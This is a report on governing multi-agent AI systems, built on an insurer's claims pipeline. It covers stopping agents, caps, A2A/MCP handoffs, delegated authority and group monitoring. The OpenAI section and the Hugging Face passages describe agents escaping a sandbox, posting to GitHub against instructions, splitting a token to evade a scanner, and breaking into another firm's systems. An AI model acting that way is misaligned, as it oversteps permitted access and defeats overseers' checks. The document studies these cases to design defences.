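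Suppose an insurer's agent attaches one customer's medical report to a letter to another customer. If the insurer restored its records to an earlier checkpoint, it would delete its record of the letter, but the recipient would still have the report. The insurer can tell the first customer what happened and ask the recipient to delete the report, but neither step restores the first customer's privacy.

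Staging could have prevented this. If letters wait in an outbox for 30 minutes, staff have time to delete a bad one. The insurer can also hold payments until 5 p.m. and cancel the wrong ones before then. Afterwards it can only ask for the money back, and a customer may already have spent it.

The agent that caused the damage shouldn't carry out the repair, since it may repeat the mistake. The *Singapore Consensus* assigns the job of reversing an agent's effects to whoever controls the environment where it acted. Repairs also need limits and approval, because a poorly written clean-up program could demand repayment from customers whose claims were valid.

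### Stopping several agents

After the next storm, the insurer uses an orchestrator that starts 12 sub-agents to assess claims in parallel. If the supervisor stops only the orchestrator, the sub-agents may continue to approve claims. The orchestrator can't be relied on to pass on the stop signal, because it may be the agent that has failed. The insurer needs a list, held outside the orchestrator, of which agents are running and which agent started each one, so that it can signal every sub-agent directly. The policy engine can also block all calls that carry the task's identifier, including calls from sub-agents that never received the signal.

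Revoking credentials can also extend a stop from one agent to others. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, revoking a credential can invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents. This works only if the sub-agents' access derives from the orchestrator's. A sub-agent that logs in with a shared permanent key would keep its access.

Withdrawing a permission must also interrupt work in progress. If a sub-agent's software checks permissions only when a task starts, a task that began at 9:00 can keep reading medical files after the insurer withdraws access at 9:05. Checking at every call prevents this, but files the sub-agent has already read remain in its context and may appear in its next handoff. The insurer therefore has to cancel the task and discard that context, after saving a restricted copy if investigators need one.

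Time limits stop agents that the signal misses. For example, each sub-agent could have permission to run for ten minutes, and a separate program could renew that permission only while the parent task is active. A forgotten sub-agent would then lose its permission within ten minutes of the task ending. Perez discusses proposals to apply the same principle to AI processors, which would stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator renewed their authorisation. Each sub-agent also needs a limit on its total running time, because one stuck in a loop could otherwise receive renewals for as long as its orchestrator ran. However, a fault in the renewal program would stop every agent, including those doing useful work.

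These methods depend on controlling every agent involved. Reid and colleagues observe that an insurer running its own claims pipeline has that control but loses it when agents cross organisational boundaries. The insurer can refuse calls from a customer's agent but can't shut that agent down. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test with reduced safeguards and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and according to Perez, OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

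### What an agent does before anyone responds

Suppose the payment agent makes ten payments a minute and a supervisor responds to an alert after fifteen minutes. By then the agent has made 150 payments of $180 each, and $27,000 has left the insurer.

actions before a stop = actions per minute × minutes until someone responds

A better stop button hardly changes this result, because most of the delay comes before anyone presses it. Halving the response time would still let the agent make 75 payments, worth $13,500. If the policy engine enforces a cap of $5,000 an hour, it blocks the 28th payment in under three minutes, after the agent has paid out $4,860. The loss stays at $4,860 however late the supervisor responds, provided the agent remains blocked until a person reviews it, even if the hour ends first.

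Caps matter more when agents act faster. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* assumes that agents take between about 100 milliseconds and several seconds per action. At the fast end, one agent completes 9,000 actions in fifteen minutes. Besides money, the insurer could cap the number of letters an agent sends and the number of records it changes each hour.

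Caps have drawbacks. After a large storm, valid claims may exceed $5,000 in an hour, and customers will wait unless somebody raises the cap. A cap also misses wrong payments that total less than the cap in any hour, such as the single $240 payment in claim F-2207.

### Can emergency stops and rollback work?

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that emergency stops and rollback may fail for agents. A kill switch that responds to particular events requires somebody to anticipate and specify them, but agents often operate in situations nobody foresaw. Rollback requires a defined safe state to return to, and after an irreversible action there may be none. They add that effective oversight can be costly enough to undermine the reason for using an autonomous agent.

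The argument about triggers is strongest against automatic switches, because a person can press a button for a reason nobody wrote down in advance. In the example above, however, the person responded after 150 payments. The insurer therefore has to choose between a fast trigger that depends on foresight and a slow one that doesn't. A spending cap avoids part of this dilemma because it responds to the total paid. The insurer has to predict that large totals matter, but doesn't have to predict why payments will go wrong.

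Narrower permissions reduce the number of events that require stopping an agent, including events nobody foresaw. Perez similarly concludes that if nobody can guarantee a stop from inside an agent, control has to move to permissions and external safeguards. But an agent with fewer tools can do less useful work.

Delayed execution gives staff a safe state to return to. For example, they can cancel a payment before it is sent. The delay has to be longer than the time people or software need to notice a problem and respond, so a five-minute hold is of little use if responding takes fifteen minutes. Some customers can't wait, such as a family that needs a hotel room tonight.

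Rehearsals test the steps that every shutdown shares, though they can't reveal what will go wrong next. The insurer could run an unannounced rehearsal with test claims, measure the time until the last action, and count the agents still running. Rehearsals also test whether staff will act. Perez cites aviation research finding that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require it. He also describes a man who was trapped in a Boston-area escalator in February 2026 and later died. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button. The transit authority then publicised the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. The first incident shows that people may not use an available stop button, but two incidents can't prove that the campaign worked.

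Some experimental evidence supports controls outside the agent. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested a separate layer that checked, interrupted and rolled back the actions of simulated robots. When conditions changed during a task, the layer reduced the rate of unsafe continuation from 100% to 22.2%, and 90.7% of recovery attempts succeeded. It detected about 61% of the problems that arose during execution, while methods that only screened actions beforehand detected none. These results come from simulation, where researchers choose the faults and can define a safe state. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that such a state will exist in practice.

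### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a stop in response to behaviour that nobody had specified in advance. The company had given some employees monitored access to a model that can work autonomously for long periods, and saw failures that its earlier tests had not caught.

In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly. Its user had told it to post results only to Slack, the company's chat service, but the benchmark's instructions called for a submission on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted to GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission but couldn't undo the disclosure, because other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

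In another case, a scanner blocked the model's action because it contained an authentication token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces that the program rejoined when it ran. As with the invoice file for the auditor in the previous section, each step could look acceptable on its own.

OpenAI paused internal access, built new tests from these incidents, and trained the model to retain instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, can pause a session, and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. Speed is one reason to let software pause the agent. Perez cites a study in which a monitor detected 94.7% of violations, an average of 3.7 steps before they happened. For an agent taking ten actions a minute, that is about 22 seconds of warning, too little for most people to respond.

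When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the remaining misses to be of low severity. In one miss, the model issued a command to end every process it was allowed to end on a machine, but the command timed out before it ran. OpenAI had restored limited access several weeks before its account and reported no serious circumvention since. It gave no detection rates, and no outside party confirmed the results. The case supports Gardhouse and colleagues' point about foresight, since the tests had missed these behaviours. It also suggests that a pause can work without foresight when few people have access and somebody is watching.

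Restarting is a separate decision from stopping. OpenAI halted some work again in August 2026 over cybersecurity risks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company assessed individual workloads before letting them resume, reduced standing privileges, and kept many workloads paused until staff could move them to more secure environments. The insurer could restart its payment agent in the same gradual way. It would first correct the triage update and test it on Saturday's claims, then issue new credentials and set a lower cap for the first week. A named person, ideally not someone whose team is waiting for the agent, would approve each increase in the cap.

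## Handing work and authority between agents

When the insurer restarts its payment agent, it will again pay whatever the assessment agent approves, and the assessment agent will again work from whatever the triage agent wrote. Correcting the faulty update repairs one agent, but the next false statement can pass from agent to agent in the same way.

A handoff passes a task and its context from one agent to another, and often passes authority too, such as the right to spend the insurer's money or open a customer's file. The context can be wrong even when the agent has the authority to act. In claim F-2207, the triage agent had permission to route the claim, but it changed "probably" to "confirmed". An agent can also send an accurate message that asks for something the agent has no right to.

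### Two protocols

Within one company, a handoff can be as simple as one program calling another. Agents from different makers need a common format, and two open protocols provide much of it.

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which many agents use to reach their tools, a server publishes a list of tools and the agent's software, the client, calls one by name. Granados (2026) explains that Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 because a model without tools can only list steps for a person to carry out. The current version, 2026-07-28, removed sessions. In earlier versions, the client and server began with an opening exchange, but now every request carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server that needs to keep information between calls issues a handle, a reference that the agent sends back as an ordinary argument. Anyone might copy a handle,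 so a server shouldn't treat having it as permission. The MCP project plans to release the next version on 30 March 2027.

Google released Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that connects agents to one another, in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. Version 1.0 came out in March 2026 and version 1.0.1 in May. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that MCP standardises how an agent uses a tool, while A2A standardises how an agent delegates work to another agent. The sending agent can see what the other agent offers and how a task is progressing, but not its tools, memory, model or plan. The receiving agent often uses MCP to do the work.

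The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* describes version 1.0 as the first stable specification. The number of adopters is a poor measure of how much work passes over the protocol, and Reid and colleagues found few firms that connected agents on purpose. Products have also taken time to adopt version 1.0. MuleSoft's connector moved to it from version 0.3 in August, nearly five months after the specification froze, according to the *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026).

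### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a customer's freezer has stopped working, and the insurer's assessment agent asks a repair firm's agent to arrange an inspection to find out why.

1. The insurer's software fetches the repair agent's card, a file at a fixed path on the firm's website. The card lists the agent's skills, the addresses where it accepts requests, the protocol versions it supports and the login it requires.
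2. The software checks the card's digital signature against the key that the firm gave the insurer when it became a supplier. Without this check, an attacker could copy the firm's card and change only the address.
3. The software chooses the first address on the card that it can use, logs in, and states the protocol version. If it leaves the version out, the repair agent will assume 0.3.
4. The assessment agent sends a message asking for an inspection and a report on the cause. The message can combine text, files and structured data, such as the claim number and the freezer's model.
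5. The repair agent could answer a simple question directly. For an inspection it opens a task with its own identifier, and the task's state moves from "submitted" to "working".
6. The engineer wants to open the compressor housing, which would end the warranty. The repair agent changes the state to "input required" and sends the question. A claims handler answers it, and the work resumes.
7. Meanwhile, the insurer can ask for the state at intervals, keep a connection open for updates, or have the repair agent send notifications to an address of the insurer's. The repair agent may send the same notification twice, so the insurer's software must not pay the inspection fee twice.
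8. The repair agent attaches the engineer's report as an artifact, the protocol's word for a task's output, and marks the task "completed". The task then accepts no further messages. A later question starts a new task, which can carry the same context identifier.

A task can also end as "failed", "cancelled" or "rejected". The insurer may request cancellation, but the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* does not guarantee that this will succeed. The task may already have finished, or the agent may not support cancellation at that stage. In the insurer's own pipeline, a supervisor can revoke another agent's credentials, but here the repair firm controls its agent's credentials.

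### What the protocols leave undecided

The state "completed" means that the repair agent has reported the work as finished. The state would be the same if the engineer had inspected the wrong freezer or the agent had invented the report. A signed card doesn't show that the work was done properly either. As Ghumare points out, a signature protects the card's integrity, but the client still has to decide whether to give work to the organisation behind the key. Even a genuine card can contain planted instructions in its descriptions, and the client's software may pass them to its model.

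The protocols also don't define which requests a sender is allowed to make. A2A requires an agent to check authorisation on every operation, such as reading or cancelling a task, but each organisation writes its own rules. Those rules are hard to apply at an A2A connection. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that an MCP request names the tool, so a policy engine can check that name against a rule, while an A2A message has no field for the skill the sender wants. The receiving agent has to infer the request from the message's content. If the assessment agent writes "please deal with the freezer at this address", the repair agent might take this as a request for an inspection or for a $900 replacement.

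AGNTCY, a project that builds identity software for agents, proposes an optional field in which the sender declares the operation, for example "inspect" for one appliance. The repair agent could then refuse a replacement request before an engineer leaves the depot. The declaration may only narrow what the sender could already request, since otherwise any agent could gain authority by declaring it. Nobody has registered such an extension, and AGNTCY has an interest in promoting one, but anyone can confirm that the protocol lacks this field.

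| Question | What A2A supplies | What the insurer has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone altered the card? | A signature | A decision on whose signature to trust |
| Is the report true? | Nothing | A source independent of the repair agent |
| May this sender ask for this? | A duty to check every operation | The rules, and a way to identify the operation |
| What does an approval cover? | A state in which the task waits for authorisation | The approval's scope, expiry and withdrawal |
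| Whose goal prevails? | Nothing | An order of priority |

A message from a calling agent carries the role "user", as a person's message would, because the role shows only which side of the exchange sent the message. The repair agent's model may therefore treat a request from any program as an instruction from the person it serves.

### Free-form and structured handoffs

In claim F-2207, the triage agent could have written its handoff as a sentence: "Power cut confirmed, food worth $290, please assess." A sentence can include any detail, which helps with unusual claims. But the triage agent can also leave out where a fact came from, and the assessment agent receives no sign that anything is missing.

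A structured handoff has fixed fields, and a program checks them before the next agent starts. The insurer could define the fields for a food claim as follows.

| Field | Rule | What the triage agent supplies for F-2207 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim number | Must match an open claim | F-2207 |
| Loss | An amount in dollars | 290 |
| Cause | One of a fixed list | Power cut |
| Evidence for the cause | Must refer to an entry on the electricity network's outage list, or to a handler's note | Empty |
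| Customer's own words | Copied from the email | "stopped on Saturday, probably a power cut" |

The fourth field is required and the triage agent has nothing to put in it, so the program rejects the handoff and returns the name of the empty field. The triage agent can then look for an outage on Saturday at the customer's address. If it finds none, the claim goes to a handler, who asks the customer what happened. No payment goes out, because the assessment agent never received a claim to approve.

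An agent may fill a required field with an outage number that looks right but doesn't exist, so the program has to look the number up and compare its date and district with the claim. A check that accepts any text would turn a visible gap into a false reference. Required fields also work badly for cases their designer didn't expect. If a neighbour's building work cut the supply to one house, the outage would never appear on the network's list, and that customer would have to wait for a handler.

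Some firms avoid the problem by passing on the whole original context, sometimes with a structured summary. According to Reid and colleagues, this leaves little room for miscommunication. If the assessment agent had received the customer's email, it might have noticed the word "probably". But the full email would also expose an agent that can approve money to any instruction an attacker had planted in it. The insurer could give the assessment agent only the fields and the quoted sentence, and leave the rest of the email with triage. That reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since a single sentence can contain an instruction.

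*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tested handoffs in a chain where one agent planned the solution, a second carried it out and a third criticised the result. The study ran eight combinations of three language models on three benchmarks and recorded what each stage received and produced. Structured handoffs with saved records markedly improved accuracy over a simple chain. The study also measured how often each stage repaired a wrong answer it received and how often it damaged a right one. These rates varied most among the critics. A checking agent that changes correct work can lower the accuracy of the whole chain, so the insurer needs both rates before it adds one. The benchmarks had known answers, which many insurance claims lack.

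### How much of the trouble lies in the handoff

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) looked at failures more broadly. Experts first read 150 traces and agreed on a list of 14 kinds of failure, with an agreement score of 0.88 out of 1. A language model applied the list to more than 1,600 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks, mostly doing programming, mathematics and general assistant tasks.

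| Group of failures | Share | Examples from the list |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), departing from the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against the agent's own stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

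Failures to ask for clarification, share information or use another agent's input make up less than a tenth of the total. Required fields act most directly on those failures, so a better handoff format won't fix a badly designed system. The insurer's triage failure would come under more than one heading in the table, since the triage agent overstated a fact and no later agent had the job of checking it. The researchers used models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, and newer ones probably fail in different proportions. The figures are shares of the failures found, so the insurer can't use them to estimate how often its own system will fail.

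### Errors over five steps

Suppose a claim passes through five steps, each step is right 95% of the time when its input is right, and no later step corrects a mistake.

chance that the whole claim is right = 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.774

About 23% of claims come out wrong, although each agent errs at most 5% of the time. If a check after every step catches 80% of the mistakes and has them corrected, the error rate per step falls to 20% of 5%, or 1%.

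chance with checks = 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.951

About 5 claims in 100 are now wrong. A single check at the end that caught 80% of the bad claims would do about as well, since 20% of 23 is between 4 and 5, and it would take less work. But a check at the end is less likely to catch 80%, because less evidence is left by then. Anyone who compared the payment on F-2207 with the approval would have found that they matched.

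The calculation assumes that mistakes at different steps are independent. If the same difficult claims cause mistakes at every step, more than 77% of claims come out right, rising to 95% if all five steps fail on exactly the same claims. The calculation also assumes that the check doesn't share the weaknesses of the step it checks. If the checker misreads the same invoices as the agent and catches only 30% of its mistakes, each step leaves mistakes in 3.5% of claims, and the chance of a correct claim falls to about 84%.

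Choosing a checker from a different company helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, picking at random among the wrong answers would produce agreement a third of the time. Errors were more correlated when models shared a maker or design. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when their makers and designs differed, so upgrading both the agent and its checker may make their remaining mistakes more alike.

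These are mostly multiple-choice questions, so models may make the same mistakes more or less often when they read insurance claims. The result still favours a different kind of check, such as the electricity network's outage list. The list can contain errors, but a customer's persuasive email won't cause them.

#### The contact list nobody had

Agents sometimes share an error because they rely on the same evidence. In the AI Village incident described in the section on logs, agents took an empty file as proof that an invented list of 93 contacts existed. Their models came from different companies, but this didn't prevent the error because the agents relied on a record that one of them had made.

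A simple check at the handoff would probably have ended the search on the first day. The system could have required any handoff that referred to the list to state the list's row count, and a program comparing 93 with 0 would have rejected the handoff. A cap on time spent would have limited the damage even if that check had failed. Apparently nothing in the system gave a person's correction priority over another agent's file.

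### Delegated authority

Reid and colleagues advise that when an orchestrator starts a sub-agent, the sub-agent's authority should generally be a subset of the orchestrator's. That authority should also be limited to what the task requires, because an orchestrator with broad permissions could otherwise pass all of them to a sub-agent with a narrow job.

sub-agent's permissions ⊆ parent's permissions ∩ permissions the task needs

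The symbol ⊆ means "lies within", and ∩ means "what the two have in common". Suppose the insurer's orchestrator starts a sub-agent to assess one food claim.

| Permission | Orchestrator has | Task needs | Sub-agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read policy records | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read medical reports | Yes | No | No |
| Approve claims | Up to $500 | Up to $300 | Up to $300 |
| Read the outage list | No | Yes | No |

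In the last row, the sub-agent can't finish its task. The orchestrator can't grant access it doesn't have, so either the outage list's owner has to grant it or the check has to go to an agent that already has it. The identity system should work out the overlap when it issues the sub-agent's credential. If the orchestrator lends its own credential instead, the sub-agent gets all the access in the second column. A fixed template for each type of task should define what access the sub-agent needs, because an orchestrator misled by an invoice could ask for too much.

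Limiting each sub-agent to its parent's authority works for one sub-agent but can fail for several. If an orchestrator may approve $5,000 an hour and gives 12 sub-agents the same limit, together they can approve $60,000 an hour. The sub-agents therefore have to draw on one shared balance, which the policy engine reduces with each approval.

#### When a sub-agent needs more

A2A version 1.0 includes a state called "authorisation required", which lets an agent stop mid-task to ask for authority it lacks. For example, an orchestrator's sub-agent that may approve only $300 could use this state when it reaches an $800 claim.

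1. The sub-agent changes its task's state to "authorisation required" and adds a note that names the claim and the amount.
2. The orchestrator can't grant $800 either. It is itself working on a task for a supervisor, so it puts that task in the same state and passes the request up.
3. The supervisor sees the specific request next to the job that she originally assigned. She might refuse an $800 approval if she had asked only for small food claims.
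4. She approves, and the identity system issues authority for that one approval. It sends the credential straight to the sub-agent, because every agent that relayed it could read it and use it.
5. The sub-agent tries again, and the claims system checks the new credential before it records the approval.

The change of state doesn't grant any authority by itself. An agent can't assume that a credential from one interruption covers later messages on the same task unless the insurer, the credential's issuer or an extension has provided for that. A2A also leaves the approval's scope, duration and withdrawal to them. AGNTCY has published an example of a signed object that the sub-agent might receive, containing the approving person, the chain of agents, the task, the action and the resource, but its own product doesn't issue such objects yet. Even that object couldn't enforce the supervisor's purpose,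 because a server can check an action and an amount against a request but can't check whether the request fits an instruction like "settle the small claims sensibly".

### The confused deputy

Some agents have more authority than the agents that call on them. The insurer's payment agent can move money and the assessment agent can't, which is why they are separate. The subset rule doesn't apply here, because the assessment agent didn't create the payment agent or lend it anything. The risk is that a weaker agent could use a stronger one to do what it can't do directly.

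Computer scientists call the stronger program a confused deputy, after a 1988 article by Norm Hardy. In his example, a compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to a system directory that also held the billing records. A user who had no permission to change the billing file told the compiler to save output under that file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records.

Suppose the insurer has a chat agent that answers customers and a document agent that fetches files for other agents. A customer asks the chat agent for the medical report on somebody else's claim, F-2199.

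1. The chat agent can't open medical reports, so it asks the document agent for this one.
2. The document agent may read every file, and it sends its own credential to the archive.
3. The archive finds the credential valid and returns the report.
4. The chat agent passes the report to the customer.

Each agent stayed within its permissions, and the archive checked the credential it received, but nobody checked whether the customer could see the file. Telling the document agent to be careful is a weak remedy, for the reasons in the section on permissions. A stronger one is for every request to carry the identity of the customer who started it, in a signed token rather than in the message text. The archive then allows the call only if both the document agent and this customer may read the file. It repeats the check at each privileged step, because a request that was legitimate when it entered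 the system may have changed after passing through three agents.

Checking only on entry would miss this case, since the customer had logged in correctly. A2A has a similar problem with task identifiers. Ghumare advises that knowing a task's identifier should never be enough to read the task. An agent should also give the same answer for a task that doesn't exist and one the caller isn't allowed to see, because different answers would let an outsider learn which tasks exist.

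The remedy has drawbacks. Each check takes time, and each service needs rules about customers as well as agents. Scheduled work has no customer behind it, so the insurer has to write a mandate for the task and check calls against that. The remedy also does not help when an attacker has deceived the person at the start of the chain and that person has the right to make the request.

Authority checks also can't fix faulty software. AGNTCY cites the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face as a consequence of tying authority to an agent instead of its task, which seems only partly right. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. A narrower credential wouldn't have closed it, but might have limited what the agents could reach afterwards.

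### Agents with conflicting goals

The insurer instructs its service agent to settle claims within a day and its fraud agent to hold claims that look suspicious. A customer claims $480 for food, her third such claim this year. The fraud agent places a hold. The service agent finds a claim close to its deadline and releases it. The fraud agent then finds a suspicious claim without a hold and places another. Both agents are following their instructions, and the loop can continue until one agent's instruction reaches the bank before the other agent reverses it.

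Asking the agents to agree would make the outcome depend on which of them produced the more persuasive text. The insurer should settle the conflict beforehand with an order of priority and build it into the claims system:

1. Legal duties and fixed limits prevail over every agent's instructions.
2. A hold prevails over a release until a named person decides.
3. A person's correction prevails over an agent's record.
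4. Speed targets apply only to claims that none of these rules affects.

Under the second rule, the service agent has no permission to clear the hold on the freezer claim, so its attempt fails and the claim goes to a handler. The handler needs a deadline, perhaps two working days, or the fraud agent could delay an honest customer indefinitely. The insurer should also track how many held claims turn out to be valid, because a rule that favours holds makes each false alarm more harmful. For some tasks, acting is the safer default. Refusing a hotel room to a family after a flood would harm them, so the insurer might let an agent book one night while a person reviews the rest.

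Conflicts between two employees' agents need a different rule, because neither employee outranks the other. If one assistant keeps moving a meeting and another keeps moving it back, the meeting's organiser should set the time, and the calendar should block changes from anyone else's agent.

An agent should treat a message from another agent as information unless the sender has authority to assign work. When the service agent writes "release this claim today", the fraud agent should receive it as a request, not an instruction. The software can mark such messages as requests, but a model may still follow them as instructions, so the main safeguard has to be the permission required to release the hold.

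### When the other agent belongs to someone else

These rules all assume that the insurer can configure both agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

| Setting | Example at the insurer | Basis for trust | What the insurer can do about a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | Its own claims pipeline | It knows where the agents came from | Inspect, change or stop any agent |
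| Several organisations accept shared rules | A repair firm's agent on an industry platform | The platform and its agreement | Refuse requests, use the platform's procedures |
| No common authority | A customer's personal assistant | Only what the insurer can verify | Refuse requests, or ask the customer to act herself |

The risks in each row carry over to the next. The repair firm's agent can misread a message just as the triage agent did, and the firm also has interests of its own. If it earns more from replacements than from inspections, its agent's report may favour replacing the compressor without making any false statements. The insurer can't read the agent's instructions to check for this bias, but it can pay the same fee whatever the report recommends and have another firm inspect a sample of the appliances.

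Identity is also harder to arrange. To call a partner's agent, the insurer usually has to register with that partner and exchange a secret, separately for each of its own agents. Five agents and 40 repair firms would need 200 registrations. A draft internet standard avoids this by using a web address on the insurer's domain as the agent's identifier. The insurer publishes the agent's public keys there, and the partner's login system reads them. MCP's current version recommends this method when the parties have not already registered. It proves which domain the agent belongs to, but the partner still has to decide whether to deal with that company.

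How an agent should choose a partner is also unsettled. A2A has no standard registry of agents, and each agent's card describes its skills in names, tags and examples written by its owner. Ghumare compares the examples to product copy. If the insurer's agent chose a repair firm by reading cards, it could pick the firm with the best-written card. The insurer should limit the choice to firms its staff have approved.

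The insurer should also send less information to outsiders. The repair firm needs an address and an appliance model, but not the policy or the customer's other claims. The insurer should keep every message it sends and receives in case of a dispute, because the repair firm holds its own part of the trace.

A customer's own assistant hasn't accepted any agreement with the insurer. The insurer can treat its messages like emails from the customer, as statements that still need evidence. The assistant may ask about her insurance claim if she has logged in and authorised it, but it should never be able to do more than she could do herself. For a change of bank details, the insurer can ask her to confirm through a channel the assistant doesn't control, such as a call to the phone number already on her policy.

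## Monitoring and limiting groups of agents

The checks on handoffs and authority in the previous section each examine one request. A group of agents can fail even when every request passes, because the failure may come from how many agents act at once or how they respond to each other. To detect such failures, an organisation has to measure the group as a whole.

### How sound agents fail together

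Suppose the insurer's assessment sub-agents check claims against a weather service that answers at most 100 requests a minute. Each claim needs 50 answers, and a sub-agent sends five requests a minute, so a claim should take ten minutes. The orchestrator checks progress every five minutes. If a sub-agent is behind schedule, the orchestrator starts another on the same claim and leaves the first running.

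The orchestrator and the sub-agents each pass their own tests. A sub-agent working alone finishes on time, and when a tester stalls a sub-agent, the orchestrator starts another. The system works correctly with 20 claims, and then 24 arrive together after a storm.

1. The 24 sub-agents send 120 requests a minute. The service answers 100 and refuses the rest, so each sub-agent gets about 4.2 answers a minute instead of five.
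2. After five minutes, each sub-agent has 21 answers instead of 25. The orchestrator treats all 24 as late and starts 24 more.
3. The 48 sub-agents send 240 requests a minute. The service still answers 100, so each sub-agent gets 2.1.
4. At the next check all 48 are late, and the orchestrator doubles the number again.

| Minute | Sub-agents running | Requests a minute | Answers each gets a minute | Answers the original sub-agents have |
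|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 120 | 4.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 48 | 240 | 2.1 | 21 |
| 10 | 96 | 480 | 1.0 | 31 |
| 15 | 192 | 960 | 0.5 | 36 |

No claim ever finishes. The original sub-agents receive 20.8 answers in the first five minutes, 10.4 in the next five, then 5.2, and so on. The total approaches 41.7, but a claim needs 50. Even with 21 claims, the total would approach only 47.6. A more tolerant orchestrator would fail at a higher number of claims, and a test with three claims would not reveal the problem with either orchestrator.

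Reid and colleagues describe a simpler case, in which a team of agents shares a daily allowance of calls to a paid service. Each agent uses the service whenever that helps its own task, and none has a reason to save calls. The allowance runs out early, which stalls even the agents that used little. Reid and colleagues cite GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, in which groups of language models drew on a renewable resource such as a fishery. Under neutral instructions, the models quickly exhausted the resource in most rounds, although a sustainable strategy was available. Newer models may do better.

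Agents can also cause harm together without sharing a resource or exchanging messages. If sellers' pricing agents each observe that competitors match every price cut, they may all stop cutting prices. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three sellers rose by roughly 36% after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms were not language models and had no channel for agreeing on prices.

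### What experiments on teams have found

*AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) found that teams of language-model agents pursuing business goals were more effective than individual agents but less aligned with what developers and users intend. Nobody had designed the teams to get around safety training. An organisation that adds agents to improve results may therefore also get more unwanted behaviour.

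*Aligning AI Teams* (2026) examined settings where cooperative teams behave differently on safety from a single agent running the same model, even though developers have aligned each member individually. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole system, and have a coordinating agent write a safety specification for the team. Together, these measures brought the team's behaviour back close to that of the single agent.

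The insurer could easily copy this arrangement, but the safety lead is also an agent, so it may share the blind spots of the agents it oversees. Its written specification is an instruction and does not enforce limits on what an agent can do. If a single agent approves claims too readily, a team that behaves like a single agent will do the same.

Researchers disagree about how much single-agent tests reveal. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) argues that such tests cannot predict collusion, cascading failures or leaks between agents. That seems too strong for cascading failures. Reid and colleagues report that in a three-stage chain Barrak tested, a flawed plan at the first stage was the strongest predictor of failure, and later agents corrected few of the errors they received. Testing the planning agent alone would therefore have revealed a good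 deal about the chain's risk of failure.

Not every failure in a multi-agent system is caused by interaction between the agents. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 197 works on the security of these systems and audits 44 that evaluate them. It calls for counterfactuals, meaning comparison runs that show what would have happened without the interaction. If one agent with the whole claim file makes the same wrong payment as the insurer's three agents, the insurer should fix the model or its instructions rather than rearrange the agents.

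### Measuring and limiting the group

| Control | What it measures | What it triggers | Where it gives false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of links | Which agents write to each place, and which agents read from it | A review of any link that nobody approved | A software update moves a shared folder |
| New-channel alert | The first use of a link that is not on the map | A block on the link and a call to a named person | An agent switches to an approved backup service |
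| Volume alert | Messages, calls or new agents, compared with similar hours | A check by a person, or a slower rate | A storm brings hundreds of valid claims |
| Cap | Agents running, calls made and money spent | A refusal to start or spend more | The same storm |
| Circuit breaker | A sign of trouble, such as the share of refused calls | A cut link, or a pause for the whole group | A supplier's service fails for reasons of its own |

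#### Maps and alerts

Reid and colleagues recommend graphing how information flows between agents and allowing agents to communicate only through monitored channels. The insurer can build the graph from its traces. The graph has to include shared files, calendars and databases as well as messages, since the AI Village's false contact list spread through a shared folder. Agents can also start communicating through a connection approved for another purpose. If all the agents may use a document archive to look up policy booklets, the graph should show when one of them starts leaving files there that another opens.

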